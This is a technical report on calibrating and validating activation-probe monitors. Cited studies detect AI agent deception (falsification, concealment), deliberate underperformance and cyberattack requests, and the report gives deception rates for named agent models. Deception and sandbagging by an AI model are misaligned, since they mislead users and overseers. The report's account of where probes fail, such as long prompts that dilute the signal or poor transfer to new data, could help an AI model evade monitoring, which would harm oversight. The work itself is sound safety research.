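The correction also assumes that the probe starts out calibrated. When positives are rare, errors in probabilities close to 1 matter much more than a balanced test suggests. Take an overconfident probe with a calibration slope of 0.43, as in the earlier example, and an intercept of zero. When it outputs 0.999 on balanced data, the true frequency of positives is 0.95, a gap of only five points. With 1% positives, the true frequency at the same output falls to 0.16, but correcting the 0.999 for the base rate alone gives 0.91.

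### Class weights

If a developer trains a probe on 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, all weighted equally, its probabilities will roughly reflect the base rate of 0.6%. Many developers instead give each positive extra weight in the loss so that the two classes count equally. Here, each positive would weigh 175 times as much as a negative, and the probe's probabilities would roughly reflect a base rate of 50% instead of 0.6%.

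To see why, consider cases with the same activations, a share $q$ of which are positive. If each positive counts $c$ times as much as a negative, the probe's average loss on these cases is proportional to

$$-\bigl[\,c\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\bigr] ,$$

and the probability that minimises it satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,\frac{q}{1-q} .$$

The class weights multiply the predicted odds by $c$, the ratio of negatives to positives. With $c = 175$, cases that are positive 5% of the time get a probability of 0.90. Dividing the odds by $c$ corrects this, but only approximately if the probe is strongly regularized or has the wrong functional form. Deleting negatives or duplicating positives until the classes are equal in size causes the same error.

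Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) use such weights for their linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper that they posted in October 2026. To study how to train a probe when almost no examples of the bad behaviour exist, they trained probes on one to ten positives and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had. One task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives.

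For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 and 3 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. The benefit also carried over poorly to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share caught at that false-positive rate fell by 3 points. Adding positives written by a language model, up to twice the original number, helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

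"Reliable" in the title therefore refers to ranking and to the catch rate at a threshold. The test sets were half positive, so they say nothing about calibration in use. A class-weighted probe could be perfectly calibrated on such a set and still overstate the odds 99-fold where 1% of cases are positive. (Balancing the test set wasn't necessary for either measure, since neither depends on the base rate. Keeping the spare negatives would have made the 1% false-positive rate more precise.)

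### What a threshold implies about costs

Many monitors only apply a threshold to the score and never use the corrected probability. But any choice of threshold depends on assumptions, even if unstated, about the base rate and how harmful false positives and false negatives are.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect a planted mistake in an earlier step of a multi-step arithmetic problem. Their default threshold maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This difference peaks at a score that positives and negatives are equally likely to receive, so by Bayes' rule, a case with that score has a probability of being positive equal to the base rate. With 1% positives, the monitor would flag any case with at least a 1% probability of being positive, which makes sense only if a missed positive is 99 times as bad as a false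 alarm.

As an alternative, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean-case scores, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1% and needs no positives, but does need many negatives. With the 500 clean problems in their dataset, five scores lie above the threshold, and the standard error of the false-positive rate is 0.4 percentage points. The two thresholds nearly coincided in their experiment because the scores of clean and corrupted cases hardly overlapped (AUROC above 0.98). However, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

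For their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of error rates in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. The resulting threshold lies where a score is ten times as likely for an attack as for ordinary traffic, which is a probability of 0.91 for a probe calibrated on balanced data. Because the weights apply to rates rather than numbers of cases, they don't imply that a false alarm is worse than a missed attack. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the threshold implies that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is an attack, the implied ratio is about 10,000. Keeping the same threshold when the base rate changes therefore changes this ratio.

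Kramár and colleagues got a lower weighted error by passing the most uncertain 8% of requests to a language model than by using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. McKenzie and colleagues pass on the cases closest to the probe's median score, rather than those closest to 0.5, because of what they call imperfect calibration. The median works in their balanced test sets because it lies between the two classes. But if only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary one, so their rule would send clear negatives to the expensive model and leave out the doubtful cases near the top of the ranking.

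### Turns and trajectories

A monitor for an AI agent has many chances to raise a false alarm, because the agent may take dozens of turns to complete a task. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring. The agents worked on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, under added pressure from, for example, a corrupted file or a conflicting order from someone in authority. A language model then judged each complete run, or trajectory, by comparing the agent's report to the user with the record of what had happened. Deception could take the form of falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), concealment or equivocation (evasive wording).

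The probes do not read the agent's own activations. The researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored its activations at every token the agent had written. The highest token score became the score of the trajectory. On trajectories from Gemini agents, the results were:

| Target | Positive trajectories | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives per turn | At 2% | At 5% |
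|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.979, the probe caught only 7 of 37 falsifying trajectories at the 1% threshold. It caught 21 at 2% and all of them at 5%. Many positives evidently have scores close to these thresholds, so a slight shift in the scores could change the catch rate a great deal. The small number of positives also makes the catch rate uncertain. Even if the trajectories are independent, 21 out of 37 is compatible with a true catch rate from 41% to 71%.

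The table counts catches per trajectory but false positives per turn. If 2% of harmless turns trigger an alarm and turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33 .$$

At a false alarm rate of 1% per turn, 18% of such trajectories would have at least one false alarm, rising to 64% at 5% per turn. Keeping that share to 2% would require a rate of about 0.1% per turn, well below any rate in the table.

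Turns in the same trajectory are rarely independent, though, and the paper's figures suggest that false alarms cluster within trajectories. At the 2% threshold, 43% of positive trajectories score below the threshold, and any negative trajectory that triggers an alarm scores higher than all of them. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% of positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order, so at most about 5% of negative trajectories can be above the threshold (0.021 divided by 0.432). If turns were independent, 28% of negative trajectories would trigger an alarm, given the paper's average of 16 turns.

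This bound holds if the AUROC and the catch rates use the same trajectory scores, as the set-up implies. In that case, either a few trajectories produce most of the false alarms, or the harmless turns used to set the threshold were harder to classify than those in the negative trajectories. A false-positive rate per trajectory would settle this. Even if that rate were 5% and 1% of trajectories were deceptive, as few as one alarm in ten might be real.

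The base rate also depends on which agent the monitor watches. On the same pressured tasks, the judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's trajectories, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's 472. If honest trajectories had the same distribution of probe scores for every agent, and so did deceptive ones, a score that meant a 75% chance of deception for Gemini 3.1 Pro would mean about a 14% chance for GPT-6 Astra. A single table for converting scores into probabilities would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

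### Which deception the training data describe

The combined detector raises an alarm when any of its three probes does. At the 2% threshold it caught 14 trajectories, while the falsification probe alone caught 21, although the combined detector had only two more positives to find. This is probably because the three probes share one false-alarm limit, so each needs a higher threshold. Covering several kinds of deception can therefore reduce the chance of catching the most common kind.

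It is difficult to train a single probe for all kinds of deception, and a probe's performance can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions in its training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. Each training example combined a factual statement with one of these instructions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

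These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers on Gemma, so a wider range could have made the choice of layer look more important. But the prompt's wording has too large an effect to ignore, even though people tend to treat it as a detail of data collection.

With the standard instructions ("Pretend you are an honest person…" and its deceptive counterpart), AUROC ranged from 0.374 (worse than chance) to 0.984 across ten datasets. On the dataset with the lowest AUROC, instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. The paper presents this as a substantial reduction in false alarms, but AUROC alone can't establish that. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.697 would catch under 6% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

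The average AUROC over the ten datasets was 0.689 with the standard instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative and 0.797 with the best instructions for each dataset. The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers picked those instructions using the test results. In a fairer check, they generated data for 16 types of deception and matched each with a probe in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16.

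### Thresholds under new conditions

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on prompts that mostly consisted of code, with benign ones averaging over 900,000 tokens. Some thresholds failed completely:

| Probe | Benign short prompts flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
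| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention over short windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The way each probe combines tokens explains much of this. In an average over 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of a hundred tokens hardly changes the score. An attention probe can give those tokens more weight, but the rest of the prompt still dilutes them. A MultiMax probe can instead score harmless prompts too high, because it adds up the highest token score from each of its heads (separately trained scoring vectors). The highest of 900,000 scores tends to be extreme even when all the tokens are harmless. The probe in the bottom row averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which probably helps because one odd token has less influence.

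An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It flagged 1.17% of benign long prompts and missed 1.34% of long attacks, but the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The probe in the bottom row missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations.

An operator would notice the MultiMax failure within minutes, because the monitor would flag most long prompts. The linear probe's failure is much harder to notice, because its alarm rate on benign prompts falls slightly, which looks like an improvement. An operator would need labelled attacks to see that the probe misses nearly all of them.

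Benign traffic alone is not enough to correct a threshold. Moving the MultiMax threshold until the probe flags 1% of new long prompts, nearly all of them harmless, would fix the false-positive rate without measuring how many attacks the probe still catches. A new threshold would probably do little for the linear probe. At the threshold tested, it flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of benign long prompts, which is barely better than flagging prompts at random.

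### What a few new cases can repair

Recalibration can't help a probe rank positives above negatives if it has lost that ability on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's deceptive role-play and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. Its AUROC was between 0.606 and 0.874, while probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950. At an AUROC of 0.606, even perfectly recalibrated probabilities would mostly stay close to the base rate.

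The activations did contain the information. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to 100 principal components (the directions of greatest variation in the role-play data) and searched for the components that worked best on each new dataset. A probe using 8 to 15 of these, with weights still learned from role-play, almost matched the probes trained on the new data. But the search used labels from the new datasets. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without those labels, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

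McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probe on a few new cases. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the new source improved AUROC, and with more of them the probe outperformed their best prompted language model. Half of the added conversations were high-stakes. If 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, finding 16 would require labelling about 1,600 randomly chosen conversations. Labelling only conversations with high scores would be faster, but it would mostly find positives that the probe already detects. Training on a balanced set of new cases also reintroduces the base-rate error, so the updated probe's probabilities would need correcting again.

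Adjusting only the intercept takes less data, but the number of positives still limits its precision. In a random sample with $k$ positives, the standard error of the intercept is at least about $1/\sqrt{k}$ on the log-odds scale. Ten positives, which require labeling about 1,000 random examples at a base rate of 1%, leave the odds uncertain by a factor of nearly two in each direction. The stated 0.90 that should mean 8% could then be corrected to anywhere from about 5% to 14%. That is much closer than 0.90, and often precise enough to decide whether a person should review an alarm. Ten positives are too few to estimate the slope as well, so any overconfidence in the highest scores, which trigger the alarms, would remain.

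## Refitting the probe: does the same direction come back?

Two linear probes trained on the same network with different data often have weight vectors that point in quite different directions, even when the probes give almost the same scores. Two studies that used separate data for each fit found average cosine similarities of 0.37 and 0.25 between the weight vectors.

### A new random seed is a weak test

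An L2-penalised logistic regression trained to convergence gives the same result for every seed, because its penalised loss has only one minimum. If two different weight vectors both minimised that loss, their midpoint would have a lower loss than either, which is a contradiction. The log loss is convex, so its value at the midpoint is no higher than the average of its values at the two vectors, and the L2 penalty is strictly convex, so its value there is strictly below the average.

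Checking that training is finished doesn't require a second seed. If the penalty $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$ covers the intercept too, the distance from the best solution is at most the length of the loss's gradient divided by $2\alpha$, so a probe with a tiny gradient and a reasonable penalty is close to that solution.

Eldagla and colleagues encountered the problem of unfinished training with their model of human preferences, which uses a reward model's frozen activations to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. It is more complicated than a probe because it learns eight directions and a set of weights for each person, but it also has one overall preference direction that corresponds to a probe's weight vector. They trained it with ten seeds on the same data. After 1,500 steps, the mean cosine between the ten overall directions was 0.82, with some pairs as low as 0.68, which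 looks like several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, the mean was 0.9999. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 0.680 to 0.681 between those two points, so it could not be used to detect that the direction was still changing.

Without a penalty on the weights, the random seed can affect the final probe no matter how long training lasts. If there are fewer examples than activations, gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training data. The probe keeps its random starting weights in all other directions, and these don't affect its scores on the training examples but may affect its scores on new ones.

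*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an artefact of training probes without a fixed seed. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six kinds of moral content, such as harm and unfairness, at 37 checkpoints early in a language model's training, and tracked the average cosine between the six probe directions. Without a fixed seed, this average jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes every 5,000 steps. The jumps disappeared when the probes used a fixed seed, while accuracy looked the same in both runs. Fixing the seed makes the checkpoints comparable, but the directions may still depend on which seed is used. Training a penalised probe to convergence would remove that dependence.

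The seed does matter for attention probes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train three copies with different seeds and average their scores.

### New data is the informative test

Eldagla and colleagues also kept the seed fixed and changed the data. Across five random train/test splits, the mean cosine fell from 0.9999 to 0.865. They then divided the 941 people in the dataset into two halves and fitted the model to each half. The cosine between the two directions was 0.372.

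Much of the difference between 0.865 and 0.372 comes from overlap. Suppose each fit gives $\hat w = w_\star + e$, where $w_\star$ is the vector that the fits scatter around and $e$ is an error that averages out over the training examples. Let $r = \lVert e\rVert^2 / \lVert w_\star\rVert^2$ be the ratio of error to signal. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $w_\star$, so if two equally large training sets share a fraction $\rho$ of their examples,

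$$\cos(\hat w_1, \hat w_2) \approx \frac{1 + \rho\, r}{1 + r} .$$

For the separate halves, $\rho = 0$, so their cosine of 0.372 gives $r \approx 1.7$. Each random split put 60% of the data into training, so two splits share about 60% of their training examples, and each has twice as much training data as a half did. Doubling the data halves $r$, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.82, close to the measured 0.865. The remaining gap may come from the splits containing the same people. With the same amount of data but no shared examples, the formula gives only about 0.54. A cosine between refits is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how much data the refits share.

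Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found an even lower cosine similarity between ordinary probes. They trained ten L2-penalised logistic regressions on Gemma 3 1B to detect toxic responses, each on its own set of 500 examples. The cosine between pairs of weight vectors averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. This is still far above chance, since random vectors with a thousand entries rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

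The loss for this kind of probe has only one minimum for each sample, and changing the sample moves that minimum. This rules out one of their explanations, that different samples lead training to different local minima.

They also consider the low cosines useful, reasoning that ten diverse probes are less likely to share blind spots. But probes with very different weight vectors can still make nearly the same mistakes, so the correlation between their scores would have been a better measure of diversity. Using ten probes as a penalty in fine-tuning reduced toxic responses no more than using one (35% in both cases), although the researchers ran each experiment with only one seed. With another training method, ten probes did keep toxicity easier to detect afterwards.

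### Different vectors, nearly the same scores

In the experiment with separate halves, the two directions worked almost equally well. On the held-out pairs from one half, its own direction was right 67.2% of the time and the other half's direction 67.0%, and the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.924. To see how that fits with a cosine of 0.372, one needs a measure that takes account of how much the activations vary. The covariance-weighted cosine (some papers call it the Mahalanobis cosine) is

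$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on some set of cases. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those cases. With $s_A = w_A\cdot h + b_A$ and $\mu$ for the average activation, the constants drop out of the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_A, s_B) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w_A^\top (h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top w_B\,\bigr] = w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B .$$

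Setting $B = A$ gives the variance of one probe's scores, $w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A$. The weighted cosine is therefore the covariance of the two probes' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is their correlation.

Take a network with two independent units, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 0.01, and two probes with weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$. The plain cosine is

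$$\frac{1 - 25}{26} \approx -0.92 ,$$

so the vectors point in almost opposite directions. The weighted cosine is

$$\frac{100 - 25 \times 0.01}{100 + 25 \times 0.01} = \frac{99.75}{100.25} \approx 0.995 .$$

Nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the unit they weight similarly. The other unit has large weights, but its activation varies so little that it hardly changes any score.

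Fitting a probe tends to produce this kind of disagreement. In a logistic regression without a penalty, the standard error of the weight on an independent direction with variance $v$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n v}$. In the two-unit network, the weight on the quiet unit is therefore 100 times as uncertain as the weight on the other. The resulting error in the score is the weight's error times $\sqrt v$, which is the same for both units. So directions in which the activations barely vary account for most of the disagreement between weight vectors, but not most of the disagreement between scores. A penalty reduces the effect by shrinking the weights on those directions.

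Standardising each unit to variance 1 would solve the problem in this example, because the units are independent. Real activations are correlated, and some combinations of units vary little even when each unit has variance 1. Wehner and Fritz standardised their activations and still found an average cosine of 0.25.

The two probes' scores agree only on data with the same covariance as the original data. If the quiet unit's variance rises from 0.01 to 4 on new data, which is still small next to 100, the numerator becomes $100 - 25 \times 4 = 0$ and the scores are uncorrelated. Two refits that look interchangeable on held-out data may therefore behave differently on data from a new source. They also can't be swapped when editing the network, since adding $(1, 5)$ to an activation has a very different effect from adding $(1, -5)$.

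One direction can also be much less accurate than another even when their scores have a moderately high correlation. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one preference direction to the dataset above and another to a different dataset. The two directions had a cosine of 0.033 and a score correlation of 0.61. On the first dataset, the direction fitted to it was right 70.5% of the time, while the direction fitted to the other dataset was right 59.8% of the time.

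### What the weighted cosine predicts

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the weighted cosine to explain when a probe for false statements works on new data. They trained logistic-regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B with datasets that covered five kinds of truth (from definitions to ethics), lies told to please a user and several kinds of deception. For each pair of datasets, they tested one dataset's probe on the other and computed the weighted cosine between the two probes, with $\Sigma$ taken from the test data. The weighted cosine predicted the AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The activations have 8,192 entries, but the researchers estimate that the data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions, which leaves many directions in which the data barely vary and which can distort a plain cosine. In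 their simulations, the weighted cosine's $R^2$ was always at least 0.95, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

The result follows partly from algebra. If $w_B$ is the linear discriminant for the test data, then $\Sigma\, w_B$ is proportional to the class-mean difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so the numerator $w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B$ is proportional to $w_A\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. This is the gap between probe A's average scores on true and false statements. Dividing it by the spread of those scores gives a standard measure of how well probe A separates the two classes, and AUROC measures nearly the same thing. Logistic regression usually approximates the linear discriminant, so the rule should hold for it too. A class-mean difference lacks this property, which would explain why *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* found that the rule fails there.

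The weighted cosine therefore explains transfer well but can't be used to forecast it, because computing the cosine requires a probe trained on labelled cases from the new dataset. With those labels, one could measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

Ying and colleagues also have evidence that a property can have more than one direction. They trained a probe on all their datasets together, then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The first five directions are perpendicular to one another, and each classified statements well across all the datasets. A low cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things.

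### Weights and activation patterns

A probe can give a large weight to a unit that doesn't carry the property. In the two-unit network from the beginning, the second unit is on average equally active for true and false statements, but the linear discriminant gives it a large weight only because doing so cancels interference.

Haufe and colleagues made this distinction in 2014, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, apply it to probes on language models. Besides the weight vector $w$, they compute the activation pattern

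$$a = \operatorname{Cov}(h)\, w .$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one unit and the probe's score, so it describes how that unit changes as the score rises. For the two-unit network, $w$ is proportional to $(1.1, -1)$. The second unit's covariance with the score is $1.1 \times 1 - 1 \times 1.1 = 0$, so the pattern lies entirely along the first unit, as does the class-mean difference.

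Their probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning contains enough to solve the problem. To get the labels, they copied each hidden state into a second run in which the model had to answer at once, and checked whether it then answered correctly. With 25 tasks, three layers and two models, they had 150 probes. They divided each task's questions into five parts and trained every probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. For each probe they then took the two most dissimilar of its five versions. The medians were:

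| Vector | Cosine of least similar pair, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Activation pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The researchers trained every probe until each entry of the gradient was below one millionth, so unfinished training probably doesn't explain the differences. But they chose the penalty separately for each version, which may explain some of the variation in the weights.

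Any two versions also share three quarters of their training questions, which makes all these figures higher than separate data would. By the overlap formula, a cosine of 0.82 with $\rho = 0.75$ corresponds to about 0.3 for training sets of the same size with no shared questions. This estimate is rough, and somewhat pessimistic because it starts from the least similar pair, but it is close to the 0.37 and 0.25 measured with separate data. The same calculation gives about 0.96 for the patterns.

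Patterns and class-mean differences are more stable than weight vectors because they are essentially averages. Computing a weight vector also requires correcting for the covariance, which divides by the small variances of some directions and magnifies their errors. The pattern and the class-mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99, but they are identical by construction for a linear discriminant, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either. The weight vectors had a median cosine with their patterns of only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

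The pattern describes where the classes differ, whereas the weights describe what the probe uses to separate them. In the two-unit network, the second unit has a pattern of zero, but the probe would rank cases much worse without it.

A pattern can also be stable for uninteresting reasons. Hidden states from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so the class-mean difference contains whatever else changes with position in the text. (Mehrafarin and Konstas show that position cannot explain all of the probes' success, because they also separate the two classes at the same position.)

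The class-mean difference seems a better starting point than a probe's weights for changing a network's behaviour, though the evidence is mixed. Bajwa and Poesio added various directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a conversation moved. For deception and high-stakes conversations, the class-mean difference moved it further than logistic-regression weights did, although the best detector on new data was a logistic regression. On one set of deception scenarios, the logistic-regression weights moved the judgement the wrong way. For sycophancy, the weights of an attention probe worked best. On new deception and high-stakes data, none of the directions changed the model's written text much.

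#### The same concept in another writer's examples

A class-mean difference that stays stable when the examples are resampled may still depend on which model wrote them. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts to write pairs of contrasting texts for six concepts, then computed a class-mean difference from each model's texts. They also split each model's texts in half and compared the halves.

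| Concept | Cosine between halves, for each writer | Cosine between the two writers |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Repetition | 0.85, 0.95 | −0.25 |

The two directions for repetition point partly in opposite ways, although the researchers read both sets of texts and found nothing wrong with them. Comparing probes fitted to two halves of one writer's texts would not have revealed this disagreement, because both halves share the writer's habits. Anyone who claims to have found the network's direction for a concept should therefore refit the probe on a new sample from the same source and on examples from a different source.

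### What justifies a cut-off

Reblitz-Richardson uses a bootstrap to decide which directions are stable enough to interpret. Each of the six moral probes takes 2,048 activations as input and is trained on 32 pairs of sentences (one moral, one neutral). The procedure draws 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, retrains the probe on each sample and computes the cosine between the new direction and the one from the full data. A direction counts as stable if its mean cosine is above 0.8. In a small OLMo 2 model, directions in the first six layers mostly failed, with means between 0.74 and 0.80, and almost all the directions in the later ten layers passed.

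A cosine of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because this procedure would give a fairly high value even for pure noise. Each bootstrap sample contains about 64% of the original pairs, and the direction fitted to it is compared with one fitted to all of them. Suppose the difference between the two sentences of a pair is random, and the differences for all 32 pairs are equally long and perpendicular to one another. For a class-mean difference, the expected bootstrap cosine is then $\sqrt{32/63} \approx 0.71$. A support vector machine ignores duplicates, so its expected cosine is about $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$, which is the cut-off.

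Real activations are not perpendicular, and the study's probes are probably somewhere between these two cases. The probes are almost always right on held-out sentences, so they certainly detect something, but passing the 0.8 threshold adds little to that evidence.

The bootstrap cosine is also much higher than the cosine between directions fitted to two separate samples. For a class-mean difference with the error-to-signal ratio $r$ from before, the bootstrap cosine is about $\sqrt{(1+r)/(1+2r)}$, while the cosine between separate samples is $1/(1+r)$. A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 therefore corresponds to only 0.44 between separate samples.

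This affects the study's main conclusion, that the network represents the six kinds of moral content separately. Their directions have an average cosine of about 0.26 in the stable layers, far below the paper's 0.95 threshold for a single shared direction. But at this level of noise, six probes for the *same* direction would have cosines of only about 0.44. The measured 0.26 is still lower, so the conclusion may well be right, but the margin is much smaller than the 0.95 threshold suggests. The average cosine was also higher with class-mean differences than with probe weights (0.41 compared with 0.22). Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to how much of the contrast between moral and neutral text each method keeps, but less noise in the class-mean differences would also raise the cosine.

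No single cosine cut-off suits every purpose. To show that a direction isn't noise, one can compare the cosine between refits with the cosine obtained by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled labels. For a claim that two concepts have different directions, the cosine between them should be clearly lower than the cosine between two refits for one concept. Someone who only needs predictions can instead measure how much accuracy drops when one refit replaces another. For all of these checks, refitting on separate halves of the data is better than refitting on bootstrap samples, as long as there is enough data to split.

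### From two refits to a calibration error

The agreement between two refits can also be used to learn about overconfidence. The derivation below is original to this report and combines the overlap formula with the theory of overconfidence described earlier.

Transform the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. (Statisticians call this whitening.) The plain cosine and the weighted cosine are then the same. Let $u$ be the best direction, and let each refit be at an angle $\theta$ to it:

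$$\hat w_1 \propto \cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v_1, \qquad \hat w_2 \propto \cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v_2 ,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $u$. The cosine between the refits is

$$\cos(\hat w_1, \hat w_2) = \cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta\;(v_1\cdot v_2) .$$

If two refits use separate data and their errors are independent, the dot product of their error components, $v_1\cdot v_2$, is close to zero in thousands of dimensions. The cosine between the refits is then about the square of each one's cosine with the best direction. For example, if the refits have a cosine of 0.64 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.8 with the best direction.

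In the earlier worked example of the overconfidence formula, a cosine of 0.8 meant that a stated probability of 0.90 corresponded to a true frequency of 0.80, even though the weights had the right length. Two refits with a cosine of 0.64 would therefore be a reason to recalibrate, even before anyone has measured a calibration error.

Without whitening, the calculation has to use the correlation between the scores. For the two halves of the preference data, that correlation is 0.924, which implies a cosine of 0.96 with the best direction. In the same worked example, a stated probability of 0.90 would then correspond to a true frequency of 0.88. Using the plain cosine of 0.372 by mistake would give a cosine of 0.61 with the best direction and a true frequency of 0.72, predicting much more overconfidence.

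In practice, a developer can split the training data into two halves, fit a probe to each and correlate their scores on a third set of cases, which needs no labels. A probe trained on all the data should be closer to the best direction than either of the two. If $c$ is the correlation and the error shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, its cosine with the best direction is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}} ,$$

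or 0.88 for $c = 0.64$. (The fraction under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a test from its two halves.)

The rule fails when the refits share errors. Shared errors make $v_1\cdot v_2$ positive, so the refits agree more closely than their distance from the best direction warrants. This happens when the refits share training examples, or when a strong penalty tilts them all the same way. The class-mean difference in the two-unit network is an extreme case. With enough data, it comes back almost unchanged each time, so the rule would place it very near the best direction, but its scores correlate only about 0.75 with those of the best probe. Low agreement between refits is therefore good evidence that a direction is badly estimated, but high agreement is weaker evidence that it is well estimated. The refits may also agree because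 all the training sets share a misleading cue.

The rule could be tested on a real network by training two unpenalised logistic regression probes on separate data and correlating their scores. At five examples per dimension, the theory gives each probe a cosine of 0.85 with the true direction, so the correlation should be about 0.72. A much higher correlation would mean that the probes share errors or that real activations depart from the theory's assumptions.

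## Sparse probes: are the same neurons or features selected again?

A sparse probe selects a short list of neurons by giving all the others zero weight. In a detailed study of one such list, refitting the probe on resampled data replaced between a fifth and two fifths of the neurons. This is probably because many neurons carry nearly the same signal, and an L1 penalty keeps one of them more or less at random. For probes on sparse autoencoder features, retraining the autoencoder also changes the features themselves.

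### How an L1 penalty picks among near-copies

With the penalty $\alpha\sum_j |w_j|$, moving a weight away from zero by a small amount $\epsilon$ costs $\alpha\epsilon$, so it only pays if it lowers the log loss by more than that. In a logistic regression, neuron $j$ therefore keeps a weight of exactly zero if

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_{ij}\right| \le \alpha .$$

Here $y_i - p_i$ is the probe's error on example $i$, so the left side measures how closely the neuron's activation follows the remaining errors. A near-copy of a neuron already selected explains almost none of these errors, so it falls below the threshold and is not selected, even if it is informative by itself. An L2 penalty has no such threshold. It adds only $\alpha\epsilon^2$ to the loss, which is negligible for small $\epsilon$, so almost every neuron gets some weight.

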